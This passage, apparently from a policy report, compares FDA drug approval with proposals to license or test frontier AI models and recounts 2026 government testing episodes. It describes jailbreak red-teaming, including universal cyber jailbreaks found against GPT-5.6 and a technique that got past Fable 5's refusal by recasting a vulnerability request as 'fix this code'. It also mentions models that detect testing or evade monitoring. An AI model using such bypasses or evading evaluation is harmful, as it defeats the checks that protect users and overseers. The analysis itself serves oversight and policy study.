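A test can also stop being useful, as ARC-AGI-3 nearly did within eight months of its launch. Once the best models answer every question, the test can no longer show which of them is more capable, or how far their abilities exceed it. Questions and answers also leak onto the internet and into training data, so a model may repeat an answer it has seen instead of solving the problem. Keeping the questions secret delays this, but makes it harder for outsiders to check that the test is fair.

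Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead an overseer to restrict something harmless. If weak elicitation makes the model look less capable, the overseer may approve something dangerous. A single score can contain both errors, and they do not reliably cancel out.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

Failing a test is usually stronger evidence of danger than passing is of safety. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 60% of those models and wrongly reports it in 2% of the others.

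| | Models with the ability | Models without it | Share with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Test reports the ability | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Test does not report it | 40 | 882 | 4% |

A failed test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 77%. A pass lowers it only from 10% to 4%, because the test misses so many dangerous models.

This asymmetry depends on false alarms being rare. Polygraph screening doesn't meet this condition, because it flags too many honest people. False alarms are usually rare in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that has completed a dangerous task has shown that it can do so. Tests of a model's behaviour are less clear-cut, because an artificial scenario may provoke misconduct that would rarely occur in ordinary use. An overseer should therefore check how realistic the scenario was before drawing conclusions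 from a failure.

A pass on a better test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability. If the test in the example detected 95% of the dangerous models, only about 0.6% of those that passed would have the ability. But overseers rarely know a real test's detection rate. They can estimate it by running the test on models known to have hidden abilities, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, although a model that has learned to hide an ability differently may be harder to catch.

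An overseer can reasonably stop a release because the product failed one well-designed test, but needs more evidence to permit one. A pass applies only to the version and conditions tested, and there may have been too few trials to reveal a rare failure. For an AI model that may recognise when it is being tested, the overseer also needs evidence from outside the tests, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use.

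## Approval before release

Medicines are the best-studied case of approval before release. The United States has required some form of approval for new drugs since 1938, so economists and doctors have had decades to measure the results.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the powder in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting but poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its toxicity, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the label called the product an "elixir", a term reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

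Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send FDA an application with evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA intervened.

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, became a common remedy for morning sickness. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA later counted 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples as an "investigational" drug.

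The 1938 law had kept thalidomide off the American market, but the scandal revived a stalled bill from Senator Estes Kefauver. The resulting amendments of 1962 required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. They also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over testing in humans.

### From laboratory to label

A new drug now goes through these steps:

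1. **Laboratory work.** The company studies the drug in cells and animals to find toxic effects and a reasonable starting dose.
2. **Permission to test in humans.** It sends FDA the results and a trial plan. Trials may begin after 30 days unless FDA orders a hold, and an ethics board must also approve them.
3. **Phase 1.** Some 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and dosage.
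4. **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first good evidence of whether it works.
5. **Phase 3.** Typically 300 to 3,000 patients take part in trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
6. **Application.** The company submits its data, including unfavourable results, with details of manufacturing and a proposed label. FDA staff often re-analyse the data themselves.
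7. **Decision.** FDA aims to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting the application, or six months for a priority drug. It either approves the drug or lists what is missing.
8. **Label.** Approval covers a stated use, and the label gives the dose and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company may not freely promote them.

FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25–30% of those that remain pass Phase 3. Only 6 or 7% therefore pass all three phases, so most drugs fail before FDA has to make a final decision. The phases also expose more people to a drug only as evidence about it accumulates.

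### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, their doctors can find the cause, and their families can testify. Deaths that occur while a good drug is under review are harder to attribute to the delay, because the patients seem to have died of their disease and usually nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved.

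An invented example shows how fear of blame can distort approval decisions. Suppose that a drug would save 2,000 lives a year if it is safe, but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 10,000 people before anyone withdrew it. Another year of trials would be certain to reveal any defect. Waiting would lose an expected 1,900 lives (95% of 2,000) and save an expected 500 (5% of 10,000). Immediate approval is therefore better, and waiting makes sense only if the chance of a defect is above one in six. But an official who approves the drug runs a 5% risk of being blamed for 10,000 deaths, while waiting carries almost no personal risk.

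Alexander Schmidt, then the head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. This imbalance can change. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS, who knew they were dying while they waited, protested outside the FDA's headquarters and helped win faster access to experimental treatments.

### Costs and benefits of drug approval

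*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's statistical model, fitted to the earlier years, predicted little or no decline, so he attributed the shortfall to the law. He judged the benefit small because he found little sign that ineffective new drugs had held much of the market before 1962. He concluded that, on balance, the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines would.

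Critics pointed out that introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared America with Britain, which had looser rules, and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The law probably made drug development more expensive, but something else was also reducing the flow of new drugs in both countries.

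Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the benefit. After 1962, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs approved on safety alone since 1938. By 1984, the FDA had judged 1,051 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Later research deals with the speed of review. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs FDA later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000 years as an extreme upper limit. This is good evidence that FDA had been too slow. It does not show that patients would do better without review, because the fees paid for more reviewers and did not change the standard of evidence.

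Review deadlines can create safety risks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and the journal published corrections. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32% had a serious safety event after approval, usually a new warning. The rate was about twice as high for approvals close to a deadline, but lower for reviews that took under 200 days. Rushing to meet a deadline therefore seems riskier than a short review, although short reviews may look safer partly because reviewers take longest over the most doubtful drugs.

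Under *accelerated approval*, which FDA introduced in 1992, the agency accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company may show an effect on an indirect measure, such as tumour size, and must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit in 43% of them, yet FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Withdrawing a drug can take years. FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

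### The case for approving AI models

The argument for a similar rule for frontier AI has five premises:

- A model could cause grave harm that nobody can undo.
- Tests before release can detect the danger.
- A public regulator can acquire the skill to judge those tests.
- The risk begins at release.
- Delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

Drug laws came after documented deaths, whereas the worst harms feared from AI are still predictions. Mark and Scher reply that governments usually wait for a catastrophe before acting, as Congress did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 mid-air collision. They add that society might not recover from losing control of a system more capable than people. The fear became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Bullock (2026) writes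 in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials in an administration that had dismissed such risks then began to consider FDA-style licensing. These concerns support licensing a few very capable models, but give no reason to license ordinary software.

The premise about tests is weaker. A Phase 3 trial measures the outcome that matters in the kind of patient who will take the drug, while most AI tests measure abilities in artificial conditions. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* recounts that a person close to the company told reporters the government had tested the model and approved its release. The government restricted it three days after the release. Supporters of licensing can answer that a regulator could refuse models that fail and let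 the others reach users in stages, as drug trials do, without certifying that they are safe. That would be worth having, but approval would then mean much less than it does for a drug.

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, which can pay far more than a government. The FDA had only a handful of full-time physicians reviewing drugs when Kelsey arrived. It became expert partly because its staff see every company's data, including failures that competitors never learn about. Bullock argues that an agency cannot build such capacity in days or months, so Congress should start before it needs strict rules. His argument supports creating the agency now but does not settle how soon it should have a veto.

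In important cases, approval at release can come too late for AI, because risks can arise earlier from internal use or theft of the weights. Requiring approval at release might even encourage companies to use a model internally for longer, since they would still benefit from it while they waited. Advocates can add an approval before training, but that decision would have to rely on forecasts of what the training run will produce.

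Whether a delay does less harm than it prevents depends on how long it lasts and who loses access. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours the collaborative testing that CAISI does over pre-approval. Delay can also weaken security. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline in June, allies lost tools they were using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

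Opponents add that America would lose ground to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the lead is too short-lived to justify giving up safeguards. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty. If the danger is real, a review of a few weeks for a few models a year would probably be justified, but an open-ended review of every update would not.

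### Three detailed designs

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable, explainable and dangerous they are. For most, the agency would set standards or require disclosure. Only the riskiest would need approval, and the agency could limit an approval to particular uses, much as a drug label does. Such approval suits a program with a defined job, such as driving a car, better than a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

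Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether drug approval transfers to frontier models. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results, and find four places where the fit is poor:

- The product is hard to define, because developers keep modifying models and combining them with other software.
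- Regulators may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are.
- Harm can spread from one system to others, while a drug mostly affects the person who takes it.
- Several companies may share responsibility for a single product, from training to final use.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval. They expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to make it more workable.

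Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal partly on aircraft certification. An aviation authority approves a design and separately approves the manufacture of copies, though it delegates much of the checking. Salvador would require one approval before a very large training run and another before deployment, followed by monitoring. His scheme covers risks that arise within the developer before release, which approval only at release would miss. He concedes that regulators would have trouble specifying when a model is ready, running reliable experiments on it, and catching developers who deploy without permission.

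### Proposals before Congress

Three American proposals would require some form of review. The terms below come from one bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and from two press accounts, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

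| | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | Representative Jayapal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Bill introduced in November 2026 | Framework published in October 2026, not yet a bill |
| What it covers | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Powerful "covered" models, before first release and after substantial changes | All AI companies, with separate approval for high-risk systems |
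| Who decides | The Energy Department runs the tests but issues no licence | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model and makes recommendations | Congress charters companies worth $1 billion or more; a new federal authority charters the rest |
| What refusal means | No express power to refuse a model that tests badly; a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part | Generally no deployment until the developer carries out the recommendations | No right to operate without a charter, and no release of a high-risk system without approval |

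The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a compulsory testing programme rather than a licensing system. A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, but could legally release a model that had performed terribly in testing. Even developers that have only begun a training run would have to take part. The ban on deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it would not cover internal use. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements.

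Gottheimer's bill is closer to drug approval. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check a model for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress abolished in 1962. This default protects companies from a slow agency, but it would also let an understaffed agency approve models by doing nothing. Experience with FDA deadlines suggests that reviewers may also rush decisions as the deadline nears. Gottheimer says the aim is safe deployment, not "stopping AI" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

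Jayapal's framework is much broader and takes bank charters as its model. Companies would renew their charters every ten years, reserve board seats for a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist, and maintain a shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger. A company could lose its charter for particularly serious misconduct, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. No company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon would have to give up one or the other. The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many businesses would need a charter. Having Congress vote on individual companies would also invite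 lobbying over each one.

Other members of Congress are working on different plans. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over release. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what form their AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

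### A licence without a licensing law

The US government has already restricted access to AI models without needing any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unless it obtained an export licence. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

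The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who uses a model through a service sees its answers but not its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that rivals can train a copy on the answers, but according to the essay, the rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

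The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order made nominally voluntary cooperation compulsory in practice. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. Drug companies have such protections because the FDA applies a published standard and must give reasons for refusing an application. The June order came by confidential letter, without review by other agencies. A senior Commerce official told Congress that the order had not needed such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

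### Constitutional limits

A licensing law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, which are rules or orders that block speech before publication. In the 1990s a federal district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, that software can be speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case.

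Drawing on the Bernstein litigation, Mark and Scher distinguish training algorithms from model weights. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument. Model outputs are harder to classify. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive them, and FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, compares AI to the printing press and the camera. Mark and Scher agree that the Constitution probably protects text a person creates with a model, but they still expect courts to permit licensing if the procedure includes enough safeguards.

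Those safeguards could change who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt court review, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. If judges applied this to AI, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas in drug approval the manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe. Supporters of licensing can cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Court relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what a speaker says. A licence would have a fair chance of qualifying if it depended only on dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, but not if it depended on a model's political opinions.

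Restricting AI research would be harder to defend, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear information secret. In 1979 a federal judge used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. AI research has a weaker link to any particular weapon, and much of it is already public.

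Other parts of the law affect how Congress would write a licensing statute. Courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance, so relying on a broad reading of an old statute is risky. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of Mark and Scher's paper, adds that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company with such an interest can demand notice and a fair hearing before the government takes that interest away.

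### Capture, incumbents and models outside the regime

A regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates. Industry fees pay for a large part of FDA's drug reviews, and charter fees would fund Jayapal's new authority. AI licensing also creates a risk that an administration could demand favours from companies that need its permission. The James Madison Institute cites China, where officials designed a registry of algorithms as a light requirement after deployment, then began withholding approval until models matched the state's ideology. Published criteria and appeals to a court would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a company may prefer not to sue a regulator whose approval it needs for its next model.

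Licensing also tends to favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that FDA regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. For the largest companies, the gain from weaker competition outweighed a modest loss of productivity. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would exempt most start-ups, but a growing company would have to bear the full cost just as it began to compete with the largest ones.

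Approval rules are harder to enforce on foreign AI models than on foreign drugs, because customs officers can stop a shipment of pills but can't stop people from downloading a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so an American court could fine an American company for publishing them in violation of the bill. A developer in China could publish the same kind of model and ignore the fine. Gottheimer has proposed a separate ban on Chinese models, but it would cover only federal agencies.

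Abiri argues against a race on the grounds that followers catch up quickly, which also limits what licensing can achieve. If foreign developers publish the weights of comparable models a few months after the American leaders, refusing a licence only delays a dangerous ability. The delay can still be valuable if banks and hospitals use it to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. It would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer than a few months to prepare.

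## Voluntary testing by government

A government without a licensing law can still ask developers to let it test their products. In voluntary testing, a public body tests what developers choose to submit but has no legal power to withhold approval. A developer can decline to take part, withdraw later or ignore the results.

### A precedent in nanomaterials

In the 2000s, companies began to sell materials made of particles less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. Such particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, and regulators had little data on their safety. In September 2006, Britain's environment department opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme. The department asked manufacturers and researchers for the data they already had on each material's properties, toxicity and uses. It received about a dozen submissions.

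The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar programme in January 2008. Companies could submit existing data under the basic part and help produce new data under the in-depth part. In an interim report a year later, the agency said that 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to the in-depth part. The agency estimated that the submissions did not cover about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale.

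Compulsory rules came much later. In 2017 the EPA began requiring companies that made or processed these materials to submit a one-time report of existing data. From January 2020, the European Union's chemicals law, which still applied in Britain at the time, required specific data on them.

A company that reported voluntarily spent staff time and risked drawing attention to a hazard, while competitors that did not report avoided both. Low participation is less of a problem in frontier AI, because there are only a few leading developers and most already have agreements with government testers. But the poor response to the EPA's in-depth programme is still relevant, because AI testers also need the developer's cooperation for anything beyond superficial testing.

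### How CAISI and AISI test models

Testing starts with an agreement between the government and a developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. In May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

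The developer then provides early access. Testers prefer a version with reduced safeguards when measuring a model's abilities, because they cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. They need the full product to measure the safeguards, and they work faster if they can see how those safeguards work. Both bodies concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. AISI also tests whether a model might sabotage research or evade monitoring.

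In one test, AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. AISI judged that it could attack at least small business networks with weak security, once it was inside them and someone had directed it to attack. Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI noted that real networks are larger and more complex.

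AISI also looked for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works across many kinds of prohibited request. OpenAI gave the testers information an attacker would not have, including the exact wording of its policies and the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

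These findings changed the product that OpenAI released, but did not establish that it was secure. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The developer normally receives the results and decides what to change. It may also publish a summary, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, and the public then learns about the government's tests from the developer.

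Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the two bodies and finds that CAISI has highly regarded technical staff but much less money and influence.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a $10 million loan | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Publication | Published its own assessments until officials stopped it in June 2026 | Findings appear in developers' safety documents |
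| Legal standing | No law sets out its duties, and developers need not follow its advice | No direct regulatory powers |
| Links to government | Part of NIST, within the Commerce Department | Works with the national cyber security agency; its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |

CAISI's position has also been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that the White House later had CAISI take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they implemented a new executive order.

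The safety document for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 has sections on cyber tests by both CAISI and AISI. The one for GPT-5.6 has a section on AISI's tests but none for CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so outsiders can no longer tell whether it found anything.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

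1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models, and a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
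5. The developer and the government together select partners for early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon and still fall outside the process. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but does not mention CAISI.

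The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may therefore decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks. The order also provided no new funding. If developers take part, the government will hold sensitive details of many companies' models, which would be an attractive target for hackers.

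### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5 and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

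On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that the safeguards could fail. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and officials had asked it for feedback. The next day officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Commerce Department then issued its export control order. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality.

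The government had evidence from a report by Amazon researchers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, has read the report and describes it in a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this should never have led to export controls.

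Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. However, every other model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris's reading supports its view that the technique gave attackers little they did not already have.

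Government officials believed the problem was serious and that Anthropic had handled it badly. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises reporting by Politico, quotes a senior White House official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official said the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

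A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Politico that there had been no begging, and that the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and by that evening the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the government has published neither the letter nor the NSA's reasoning. Officials may also have had another motive. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company.

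Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. CAISI and Fall appear to have had little influence on the decision, which senior White House and Treasury officials dominated. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the controls were already in force.

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. By the time Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often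 than before.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had prompted the controls. The public could not check Anthropic's account because CAISI was not publishing its assessments.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this continued earlier work, but Anthropic's newest public model had been offline for 18 days, which gave the company a strong reason to offer more.

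The episode also showed that there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, though it would have to check the scores companies gave their own products.

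### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and the government had asked for a limited release. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wider launch within weeks, but it did not want the process to become the long-term default.

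The government approved about 20 organisations as customers, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* quotes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, he wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

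OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process. No law required the delay, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But two weeks earlier the government had effectively taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to comply with the request.

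The two cases are hard to reconcile. Anthropic lost Fable 5 over a narrow technique, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find more. Two differences may explain the outcomes. OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use, and OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials relied on these differences.

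### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework required by the executive order by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details shortly before officials were due to brief them. It adds that companies left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join.

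The benchmarks are classified, and an official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts either. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret as of 10 September. Participants did not have to publish test results or disclose that they had taken part.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

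Also in September, the US government asked for its testers to get access to new models before AISI. A government may reasonably want to be the first to examine a technology developed in its own country. But if this leaves AISI less time with a model before launch, developers may have less chance to fix the problems AISI finds. AISI's several rounds of work on GPT-5.6 show how useful that time can be.

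### Whether testing should remain voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. Officials produced the framework in two months, while Congress was still debating mandatory approval and the audit-based FRONTIER Act. AISI and OpenAI could also test, repair and retest GPT-5.6 without waiting for a formal ruling at each stage. A statute would take longer to write and change, which matters when models improve every few months.

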